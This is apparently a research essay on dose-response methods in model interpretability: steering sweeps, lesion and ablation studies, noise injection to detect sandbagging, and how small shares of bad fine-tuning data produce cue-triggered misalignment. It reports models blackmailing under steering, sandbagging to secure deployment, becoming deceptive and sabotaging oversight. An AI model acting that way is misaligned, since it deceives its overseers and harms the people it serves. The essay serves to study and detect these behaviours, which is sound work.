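Coherence checks miss a model that writes perfectly good answers but no longer pays attention to the question. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make yes-or-no judgments, offers a way to find such cases. It requires two kinds of test question: ones where the behaviour is appropriate and ones where it isn't. For tool use, the hit rate H is how often the model calls a tool when it needs one, and the false alarm rate F is how often it calls one when it doesn't. Then

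sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(80%) = 0.84. Sensitivity measures how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart. The criterion measures the model's reluctance to act.

Suppose that steering lowers the hit rate from 80% to 50%. The table shows two ways in which this could happen.

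| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| More reluctant model | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Confused model | 50% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The more reluctant model still distinguishes cases where a tool is useful from cases where it isn't, but it calls tools less often. The confused model has mostly lost that ability. Both have the same hit rate, so the hit rate alone can't distinguish reluctance from confusion.

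Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used these measures to choose steering strengths. They steered models towards using tools and tested them on 600 questions, half of which needed a tool. They considered only strengths at which sensitivity stayed within 25% of its unsteered value. Steering within this range made a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model call a tool on 55% of questions, up from 37%. Its criterion fell from 0.39 to −0.13, meaning it became more willing to call tools. One of the 16 models tested had no usable strength.

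Dong and colleagues' controls show why this check is needed in addition to a coherence check. In a related experiment, models answered Yes or No to questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. The researchers tested two random vectors on each of four models, scaling each vector until it changed the gap between the model's scores for Yes and No about as much as the real steering vector did. Four of the eight random vectors barely moved the criterion, and the other four made the model give practically the same answer to every question.

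A model that always answers No when asked whether to act looks extremely cautious, and each No is a coherent reply. If an experimenter tested only questions where acting is wrong, the model would get a perfect score. Adding questions where acting is right would show that the model no longer distinguishes between the two kinds of question.

The criterion can also reflect a bias toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed the question for 16 models, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that No meant acting. Four of the models still mostly answered No, so their apparent reluctance to act was largely a bias toward that word. Experimenters who steer Yes-or-No answers should therefore ask the question both ways.

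The same test would work for refusals, since refusing is appropriate for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. It doesn't work for blackmail, which is never appropriate in the scenario, so the experimenter has to rely on measuring coherence, comparing against random vectors and reading the outputs.

### Which reversals survive

Few of these reversals can be read as a working model changing its choice. Gemma's fall in blackmail at +2, the collapse of Yap's autonomy effect and Pinto's OLMo case all fail the coherence check or its equivalent. The inverted U in trait scores probably fails too, although we can't tell from average scores whether the trait also faded in the answers that still made sense. Self-correction does rise at first, because the model needs to go somewhat wrong before it can correct itself, but it then declines because the model loses that ability. The fall in blackmail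 under calm passes the check best, but it is not a reversal, because blackmail fell steadily as the push towards calm grew.

A better candidate for a changed choice comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic computed vectors for 171 emotions from short stories and steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with some of them. According to Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*, Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of unsteered runs of a similar scenario. *Registering a prediction based on Anthropic's emotions paper* quotes a rate of 72% when the model was steered towards desperation and 0% when it was steered towards calm. The steering vectors were only 5% of the typical length of the activations.

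Crypto India Magazine also reports that moderate anger increased blackmail but that the pattern changed at high strength. The model might well have done something else there, such as exposing the affair outright, while still writing fluently. To establish that, an experimenter would need to measure the coherence rate at high strengths, test random vectors of the same length and count the actions the model took instead of blackmail.

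## What partial damage shows about function

When heavy damage stops a brain or a model from working at all, researchers learn little about what the damaged part normally did. Smaller, graded damage can help show whether an ability depends on one particular part or mainly on how much remains intact. Psychologists studied this question in rats long before researchers removed parts of language models.

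### Lashley's rats

In experiments published in 1929, Karl Lashley removed different amounts of rats' cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and counted their wrong turns in mazes. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, rats with larger lesions made more errors, especially in harder mazes, while the location of the lesion made little difference. Lashley called the effect of size "mass action". He explained the small effect of location by "equipotentiality", the capacity of any intact part to take over from a destroyed one.

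Lashley had few animals at each lesion size. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley followed up with 127 lesioned rats and 60 intact ones. After an initial round in other mazes, they trained nearly all of these rats in the same maze, which had eight blind alleys.

| Cortex removed | Average errors during training |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
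| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |
| 50% or more | 950 |

The last two averages come from few rats. Lashley and Wiley fitted a curve in which errors double with every additional 10 percentage points of cortex removed. Earlier data had suggested that lesions did little below a threshold of 15% to 20%. That threshold disappeared in the larger sample, where even rats that had lost less than 10% made about 60% more errors than intact ones. A curve that keeps doubling starts out shallow, so its early part can easily look flat when there are few animals.

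Another of the 1929 findings didn't hold up. Lesions had seemed to do disproportionate harm in complex mazes. For intact rats, a maze with eight blind alleys was 6.5 times as hard as a maze with one, but for lesioned rats it was 20.6 times as hard. Lashley and Wiley compared mazes that had the same plan but 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys. Judged by errors, the longest was 5.5 times as hard as the shortest for intact rats and 5.6 times as hard for lesioned rats. The 1929 mazes had also differed in layout, and more of the 1929 rats had very large lesions. Either difference could have caused the earlier result.

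The evidence for equipotentiality is weaker than the evidence for mass action. Lashley and Wiley compared groups of rats that had lost about 16% of the cortex, with each group's damage mostly in a different area. The groups with damage to the areas for movement, touch and vision averaged 154 to 173 errors, but the group with damage to the hearing area averaged 92. That gap could be due to chance, and Lashley and Wiley called their data inconclusive.

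Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, found clearer signs that location matters in Lashley's own data on rats that had learned a maze before surgery. Among rats that had lost 11.6% to 14.9% of the cortex, those with lesions that included the parietal area made significantly more errors after surgery. Four rats with little or no parietal damage showed no significant increase, though four are too few to establish that damage elsewhere is harmless. Lesion size also mattered, because five rats with parietal lesions of less than 5% showed no deficit.

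Size and location are hard to separate because a larger lesion is more likely to include any given spot. Suppose running a maze depends on one tiny spot and lesions fall at random. Lesions covering 20% of the cortex would then disable 20% of the rats, and lesions covering 40% would disable 40%, so average impairment would rise steadily with lesion size although no rat was partly impaired. The rat cortex doesn't seem to be that simple, since lesions in every area did some harm. But rats with equally large lesions could perform very differently. Two of Lashley and Wiley's rats had each lost 29.4% of the cortex, and one made 38 errors in the shared maze while the other made 1,192. Location doesn't explain these differences either, because for almost every rat that did surprisingly well, Lashley and Wiley could find another with nearly identical damage that did badly.

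### Opposite deficits from one network

Neuropsychologists often look for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, explain why one of these patients isn't enough. Someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but not be able to run, because running demands more of the same knee. In dose-response terms, running has a lower midpoint for damage than walking. A patient with the reverse pattern would rule out this explanation, and many researchers would then infer that the two abilities rely on separate modules.

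Experiments on artificial networks cast doubt on that inference. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a network to turn written words into their meanings, then damaged it to imitate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient might read "river" as "ocean". *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the method. The training set had 40 short words, and each meaning was a pattern of 68 features, such as having legs. Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections, or added noise to the connections, at a range of severities. They made 10 random lesions of each type.

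Damage almost anywhere in the network produced the mixture of errors seen in patients. The network confused words with similar meanings ("cat" and "dog"), similar spellings ("cat" and "cot"), or both ("cat" and "rat"). Spelling errors were more common after damage near the input, and meaning errors after damage near the output. The presence of one kind of error therefore didn't show which part was damaged, although its frequency gave a clue.

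Removing the same share of connections also did much more damage in some places than in others. The network still read 35% of the words correctly after losing 30% of the connections leading from the letters. It read 40% correctly after losing all the connections from the meaning units to a "clean-up" layer, which helps correct slightly wrong meanings. After a lesion to the connections leading back from that layer, it read 75% of food words correctly, compared with at most 34% in any other category. This effect did not recur in a second network trained from different random starting values, so it may not reflect a module for food.

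Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a network of this type to produce opposite deficits for concrete words, such as "cow", and abstract words, such as "plan". Damage to the route from letters to meanings mostly harmed abstract words, while damage to the clean-up route mostly harmed concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* (not the Thomas who reanalysed Lashley's data) attributes this to concrete words having more features, which let them make better use of the clean-up route and depend less on the route from letters. Neither route was a module for one kind of word, and random damage to the same route could produce either deficit.

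Malharin and colleagues tested a simpler network without intermediate layers. They trained 10 networks, made 10 copies of each and removed 10% to 80% of the connections in steps of 10 percentage points. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, performance on abstract words fell more on average, but at every dose some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always reduced performance on concrete words more.

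*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in such networks are just the two tails of a bell curve. Anyone who picks the two most extreme cases out of 100 lesions is likely to find opposite deficits. The average over many lesions is better evidence, and in the network Malharin and colleagues built, it shows a partial division of labour between the two sets of connections.

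Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, likewise advise repeating random lesions at every level of damage. They also found that adding noise to connections can have different effects from cutting them. In one model of how people name things, noise harmed the naming of animals more than the naming of artefacts, while cutting connections harmed both. With a different training set, cutting connections harmed the naming of artefacts more.

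### Removing transistors from a processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested lesion methods on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Nearly half of the removals made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. Others stopped only one game, which could lead a researcher to conclude mistakenly that a transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

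A transistor contributes to some tiny step, such as adding two bits, that one game may need when the others don't. Removing the transistor correctly shows that the game depends on it. But it is a mistake to describe the transistor's function in terms of the game, and removing the transistor gradually would not correct that mistake.

Defenders of lesion studies can reply that games were the wrong behaviours to test. If Jonas and Kording had tested addition or memory access, the lesions might have grouped the transistors by what they do. Brains also have more redundancy than processors and can reorganise after damage. These are good reasons not to dismiss lesion studies of brains. But language model researchers face a similar risk when they name a component after the only task they tested it on.

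### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

An experimenter who removes a component of a language model has to decide what to put in place of its output. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resampling ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen prompt.

Suppose a component's output is a single number that usually lies between 4 and 6, averages 5, and is 6 on the prompt being tested. Zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 5, and resampling replaces it with the output from another prompt, such as 4.3. Later layers have never received a zero from this component, so zero ablation may disrupt them even if the component carries no useful information about the prompt. Mean ablation usually causes less disruption, although the average of very different outputs can be unusual too. Resampling uses only outputs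 that occur in practice, but it can bring in misleading information from the other prompt, so the experimenter should repeat it with several prompts.

To remove the component partially, the experimenter can mix its output with the replacement:

(1 − λ) × original output + λ × replacement

At λ = 0.5 in the example, zero ablation gives 3, while the other two methods give 5.5 and 5.15. "Half removed" is therefore a much larger change under zero ablation.

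An experimenter can also remove one direction from the activations and leave everything else intact. If r is a vector of length one in that direction, partial removal replaces the activations h with

h − λ(h·r)r

where h·r measures how much of the direction h contains. With h = (5, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8), h·r is 7. Setting λ to 0.5 gives (2.9, 2.2), which contains 3.5 of the direction, and setting it to 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), which contains none. Unlike steering with a fixed vector, this changes each activation in proportion to how much of the direction it contains. It also has a natural end point at λ = 1, which steering strength lacks.

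The dose also depends on how many layers are ablated. Each layer of a typical language model adds its output to a running total, so repeated removals compound. Removing 10% of a direction at each of 48 layers leaves 0.9^48, or about 0.6%, of the original amount, unless later layers add more. A graded version of the ablation that made Gemma produce gibberish would therefore need very small values of λ or fewer layers.

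AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, varied the number of units removed instead. They used a method from brain imaging to find units that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They removed increasing shares of the most selective units, up to 1%, and compared the results with those of removing the same number of random units. Removing the selective units severely impaired the models on language tests, while removing random ones did not. This is contrary to equipotentiality, which would predict similar effects from equal amounts of damage, regardless of location.

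### Backup parts and self-repair

A part can matter even if removing it has no effect. Suppose parts A and B each send a signal of 1, and the model performs some function whenever the total is at least 1. Removing either part alone leaves a total of 1, so the model still performs the function.

| Removed from A | Removed from B | Total signal | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0 | Works |
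| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | Works |
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 | Works |
| 40% | 40% | 1.2 | Works |
| 60% | 60% | 0.8 | Fails |
| 100% | 100% | 0.0 | Fails |

An experimenter who ablates one part at a time would conclude that neither part is involved. A finer sweep of A alone wouldn't help, because the response stays flat all the way to complete removal. Only reducing both parts reveals the function, with a threshold at half strength. Testing every pair soon requires many runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and these form 523,776 pairs.

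In this example, B sends the same signal whether or not A is present. In real language models, other parts can also change their output to compensate for a loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and other layers then contributed more to the right answer. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts during training and so might be expected to produce this effect.

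Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for the loss of single attention heads in several model families. The compensation was incomplete and varied considerably between prompts. Some of it came from the final layer normalisation. Removing a head can reduce the size of the activations, and the normalisation then scales up what is left. This rescaling restored up to 30% of a head's direct effect without any contribution from a backup component.

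The drop in performance after an ablation can underestimate how much a part normally contributes, because other parts may compensate for the damage (self-repair). An experimenter can detect this by measuring the part's direct contribution before removing it and comparing that with the drop. Recording the other parts' outputs at each value of λ would also show how much damage it takes before they begin to compensate.

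### Noise as a test for hidden ability

Damage can also raise performance if it disables something that was holding the model back. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) used this effect to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that sandbags on tests of dangerous abilities could seem safer than it is.

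They added a random number to each of the model's parameters, or in some experiments only to those in certain layers. The numbers came from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which served as the dose. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and ran the whole sweep with five random seeds. They then calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

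Random damage can do little to improve the performance of a model that is already performing as well as it can. Sandbagging requires an extra step, such as following an instruction to answer wrongly, and noise may disrupt that step before it destroys the ability being tested. Noise can therefore reveal sandbagging if it disrupts the sandbagging at a lower dose than it disrupts the ability. At high doses, models fail whether or not they were sandbagging.

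Tice and colleagues made models sandbag in three ways. They told some models to answer wrongly. They fine-tuned others to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Third, they asked Mistral Large to do its best on school maths problems, but then showed it a developer note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. The table shows some of the improvement ratios. Each is an average over several tests, except the one for Mistral Large, which comes from a single test.

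| Model and test | Normal performance | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school maths | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B with password lock, school maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large with developer note, school maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Among the combinations of model and test where Tice and colleagues told the model to sandbag, they could check for statistical significance in 17. In all 17, the ratio was significantly higher than when the model performed normally. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right 96% of the time on models it had not seen. But honest and sandbagging ratios can be close, such as 1.14 for an honest Llama on maths and 1.18 for a sandbagging Llama on hazardous knowledge. Tice and colleagues argue that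 their method doesn't need a non-sandbagging version of the model for comparison, but going without one would be risky for a ratio in this range.

A large ratio also doesn't mean that the model has recovered its full ability. On questions with four options, a model that deliberately avoids the right answer might score 5%. Noise that made it answer at random would raise the score to 25%, a ratio of 5, without showing how well the model could do. The increase would still be good evidence of sandbagging, because a model needs some information about the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

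The Mistral Large result is more convincing evidence of recovery. In two of the noised versions, accuracy rose from 67% to 100% on 30 problems that required written calculations. Picking the best of many versions inflates the score, but that is unlikely to explain this result. If each answer still had a two-thirds chance of being right, the chance of a perfect score in any of 500 versions would be less than 0.3%. Without noise, the model had openly reasoned that correct answers might jeopardise its deployment. The two perfect versions never mentioned the note's incentives. The noise might have disrupted a decision to underperform, or only the model's attention to the note.

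#### When only some seeds work

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reports a replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 350 maths questions, 10 seeds and five noise levels. Noise revealed the hidden ability for only some seeds. The model sandbagged mainly by guessing without working through the problem, and its accuracy was closely related to how often it did this. The noise seems to have helped largely by making the model write out its reasoning again.

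In the original experiment, Tice and colleagues drew new random numbers at each noise level, so neighbouring doses differed in the pattern of damage as well as its size. The replication's author meant to keep the same pattern for each seed and only scale it up, but was not completely certain that the code did this. For some seeds, a small amount of noise lowered the score but a larger amount of the same noise raised it, so testing only the small dose would have made those seeds look useless.

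Differences between seeds also limit what we can conclude from a negative result. Tice and colleagues found that a single seed exceeded the highest ratio for normal performance 61% of the time for Llama-3-8B. If seeds succeeded independently at that rate, all five would fail less than 1% of the time, but at a 20% success rate they would all fail about a third of the time. Using more seeds helps, and in three combinations of model and test the best score kept rising up to 100 seeds.

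More seeds won't help if noise destroys the ability before it disrupts the sandbagging. Tice and colleagues expect this could happen on harder tasks, such as software engineering, which may depend on more fragile skills. They also had only one case of a model sandbagging without being instructed or specially trained to underperform. It remains unknown whether noise would expose sandbagging that a model picked up during ordinary training.

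## Whether small amounts of bad training data are harmless

Almost any large training set contains some wrong or harmful examples, and removing them all takes a lot of work. Developers would therefore like to know whether some share is low enough to ignore. Some experiments seem to show such a threshold, but others, which measure different outcomes, find effects well below it.

### The case for a threshold

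Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad examples. Some sets mixed insecure code with secure code, and others mixed subtly wrong health advice with correct health advice. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure and when 25% of the health advice was wrong. At 5%, the misalignment score was zero for both.

These thresholds depend partly on a strict definition of misalignment. An answer counted only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Merely wishing for more power did not count. Wang and colleagues also warn that 25% is not a lower bound, because earlier researchers had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

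The gap between 25% and 75% could arise even if bad health advice is no more potent than insecure code. Insecure code caused less misalignment even when all the examples were bad, and a lower ceiling can raise the share of bad data at which misalignment becomes detectable. Suppose two kinds of bad data follow the Hill formula with n = 2 and a midpoint at a 50% share, but have ceilings of 40% and 4%. The rate of misaligned answers then reaches 2% at a share of about 11% for the first kind and 50% for the second, so an experimenter who can't detect lower rates would report very different thresholds even though the two kinds differ only in efficacy.

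*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a larger sweep on GPT-4o, covering code, finance, health and law. Each set again had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The rest were either obviously or subtly wrong, except in code, where they were all obviously wrong. Ouyang and colleagues trained three models on each mixture. They measured task performance on 100 questions from the same domain, and moral alignment on questions from earlier research on emergent misalignment.

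In finance, health and law, task performance rose steeply as the share of correct data went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. In code it improved more gradually. Moral alignment was more robust, falling noticeably only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and in code it hardly changed at any mixture. Subtle errors harmed task performance less than obvious ones did, but in finance and law they harmed moral alignment more.

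The sweep supports a high threshold for broad misalignment, but it is less informative about small doses. Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about sets with 10% to 25% wrong data. In the abstract they report a dramatic loss of task performance but not of moral alignment, in the results they call both effects insignificant, and in the conclusion they describe a dramatic drop in both. Their zero dose is the original GPT-4o rather than a model fine-tuned on correct examples, so any damage at 10% wrong data could come from the fine-tuning itself.

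### Thresholds that move with the test

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data and tested the resulting models for dishonesty in two ways. The first test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. On this test, 1% bad data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25% relative to the original model. The second checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning. Hu and colleagues report that deception on this test increases at 2% bad data in Qwen, but only at around 30% in Llama-3.1-8B.

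The figures of 2% and 30% are weak evidence of a threshold. The reported percentages are consistent with about 180 answers at each dose. That would mean Qwen gave 34 deceptive answers without bad data and 41 at a share of 2%, while Llama gave 46 without bad data and 55 at 30%. If the bad data had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Llama's deception rate also fell almost to its starting level when the share of bad data reached 50%, so the rise at 30% may have been chance. Qwen's rate kept rising until the share reached 10% or 20%, which makes a real effect more plausible for Qwen.

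The choice of zero-dose baseline can matter as much as the choice of test. With 2% bad data, Llama's honesty score was about 10% lower than the original model's, but around 40% lower than that of a model fine-tuned only on the ordinary data. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently raised the score, so a comparison with the original model hides most of the damage.

### Changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues found that with 5% bad data, for both code and health advice, the activity of the model's internal "toxic persona" feature had already risen substantially, while the misalignment scores were still zero. Steering with this feature causes misaligned answers, so its rise is more worrying than a rise in an arbitrary feature. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test too, but other tests showed that it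 had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

An exploratory experiment on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters found a similar gap between activations and behaviour. The experimenter mixed bad medical advice with good and compared each model's activations with those of a model trained only on good advice. The activations moved 28% as far with 5% bad advice as they did with 100%, and 45% as far with 10%. In answers to a broad set of open-ended questions, misalignment became noticeable only when all the advice was bad, though questions optimised to bring out bad answers revealed it at 50%.

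A gradual internal change can produce this pattern without any threshold in the model. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −8 and training on purely bad advice adds 7, which gives a rate of 27%. If the log-odds move in proportion to the activations, 5% bad advice adds 28% of 7, or 1.96, which brings the log-odds to −6.04 and the rate to 0.24%. At 10% bad advice, the rate is 0.8%. An experimenter who collected 100 answers at each dose would probably see no misaligned answers at 5% and at most one at 10%, even though the model had changed at both doses.

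However, activations also change when the training data is harmless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares training on a mixture of bad data from four domains with training on a harmless mixture of the same size and variety. One measure of internal change rose by 128.2 units with the bad data and by 115.2 with the harmless data, so about 90% of the rise did not depend on the data being bad.

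The Llama experiment partly deals with this problem by using a model trained on good advice as the baseline. But two models trained on different samples of good advice would also differ somewhat, and because a distance can't be negative, even harmless differences count as movement. Training a second model on a different sample of good advice would show how much of the 28% these differences explain.

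### Insecure code diluted with ordinary chat

Even a behavioural test can reveal an effect at low doses if its questions resemble the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary chat and the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiment, with the code making up 0% to 100% of each mixture. The chat paired requests from a public dataset with helpful, harmless answers written by GPT-4.1. The researchers trained three models per mixture with different random seeds, and six for some mixtures.

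The researchers asked each model eight standard questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected 100 answers to each. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The instruction contains nothing harmful, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

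| | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Coding format, 20% insecure code | Coding format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

An experimenter who asked only the standard questions would conclude that even 90% insecure code in the training data is almost harmless. Betley and colleagues found a 20% misalignment rate with insecure code alone, so replacing a tenth of the code with chat seems to remove nearly all of the visible effect. When the questions use the coding format, most of the increase in misalignment has already happened by the time insecure code makes up 20% of the data. In GPT-4o, raising that share from 20% to 90% adds less than three percentage points. Any threshold for this measure must lie well below 20% insecure code, and Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment at 5%.

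They call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when the prompt contains a cue. Cues other than that template also raised misalignment, such as placing the question inside the code of a web application or merely adding that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

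The cue concerns code, but the resulting misbehaviour is as broad as in other cases of emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad data both shifts the model's general tendencies and teaches it to behave differently in contexts like the bad examples. Diluting the bad data suppresses the general shift much more than the context-specific behaviour.

Bad examples also seem to do less damage if enough good ones come after them than if the two are mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 chat examples. On questions in the coding format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. This was about ten times the rate with standard questions, but far below the 22.3% for a model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code.

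### Poisonous fish recipes

The insecure code looks nothing like ordinary chat, which might make it easy for a model to treat the two separately. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the good and bad examples are both recipes. It contains recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. One recipe for baked cod calls for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous fish recipes.

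The test paired each standard question with a version that mentioned fish or the sea. After training on data that was 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the matching standard questions. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a general truthfulness check would not have found a problem either.

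The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. In the main text, Dubiński and colleagues report no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share of bad data. In their more detailed results, however, GPT-4.1 gave some at 10%, and more as the share rose. The cue strengthened the misalignment, but some appeared without it.

### Averages that hide reversals

The average rate of misaligned answers over the eight questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but some individual questions didn't follow that pattern. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish, no matter what it took, in the coding format, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share. On other questions, misaligned answers appeared suddenly above some share. The average can still rise throughout if increases on some questions outweigh decreases on others.

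| Share of bad data | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 90% | 20% | 60% | 40% |

A researcher who asked only question A would conclude that adding bad data beyond 20% makes the model safer, and the average alone would not show that the model's behaviour on A had reversed.

Dubiński and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain the real reversals. They trained six models at each share (20%, 50% and 90%), and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Picking the highest and lowest points after seeing the data makes such a gap easier to find, but six models per share protect well against one odd training run.

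The cause of the reversals is unclear. Models trained on a lot of code may increasingly answer with code, which Wang and colleagues' grader doesn't count as misaligned. They suggest this is one reason their insecure-code models scored lower for misalignment than the ones trained on bad advice. Reporting the share of code answers at each dose would test this explanation. Reporting coherence serves a similar purpose in a steering sweep.

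An average can also hide differences between kinds of misbehaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour on the standard questions could score very differently on individual behaviours. A share of bad data that leaves the overall rate unchanged could therefore make a model more deceptive and less abusive. However, Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

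### What the benign data teaches

A 20% share of bad data can mean different things depending on the other 80%. If the rest consists of good answers to the same kind of question, the model learns that such questions usually get good answers. If the rest is unrelated chat, the model sees only bad answers to those questions. The table gives the share of bad data in the whole set and among examples of the same kind, for one mixture from each of four experiments.

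| Experiment | Bad data | Benign data | Bad share of whole set | Bad share in its own context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 25% | 25% |
| Llama experiment | Bad medical advice | Good medical advice | 50% | 50% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code | Insecure code | Ordinary chat | 20% | About 100% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, recipes | Poisonous fish recipes | Safe recipes without fish | 20% | 100% of fish recipes |

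This may explain why a cue brings the misalignment back so strongly in the experiments with insecure code. If so, a coding cue should increase misalignment less in Wang and colleagues' mixtures, where secure code provides good answers in the same context. The most direct test would train models on the same bad examples mixed with each kind of benign data, then ask every model both sets of questions.

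In *ContextLift*, an experiment on a defence, Mai and Kaczér (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, either alone or diluted to 10% with ordinary chat. They then asked the model standard questions, standard questions preceded by a sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field, and requests for advice in that field.

| Training data | Standard questions | With a cue | Requests for advice |
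|---|---|---|---|
| Security, all bad | 36.0% | 63.4% | 91.3% |
| Security, 10% bad | 2.1% | 11.5% | 83.3% |
| Legal, all bad | 37.7% | 69.5% | 94.1% |
| Legal, 10% bad | 2.4% | 16.9% | 82.9% |
| Medical, all bad | 34.4% | 75.3% | 98.3% |
| Medical, 10% bad | 1.7% | 22.0% | 95.5% |

Dilution made the models less dangerous on standard questions and, to a lesser extent, on questions with a cue. But the model trained on 10% bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers to 95.5% of requests for medical advice. The model learned these answers directly, so they aren't emergent misalignment, but that share of bad data is still not harmless to patients.

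Mai and Kaczér then added more benign data, equal to 20% of the training set. Generic examples lowered the rates with a cue only a little, to between 7.5% and 18.3%. In another version, they replaced half of these examples with copies of the other half, adding to each copy a sentence from the training set about a user's situation and keeping the good answer unchanged. This version lowered the rates to between 2.0% and 4.1%. Both versions contained the same amount of benign data, so the difference must come from its content. In a separate test on models trained on purely bad advice, copies without the extra sentence did not help.

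Even standard questions can reveal misalignment after unrelated chat is mixed into bad training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding chat to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, and that the kind of advice mattered far more than whether chat was included.

#### When dilution strengthens the effect

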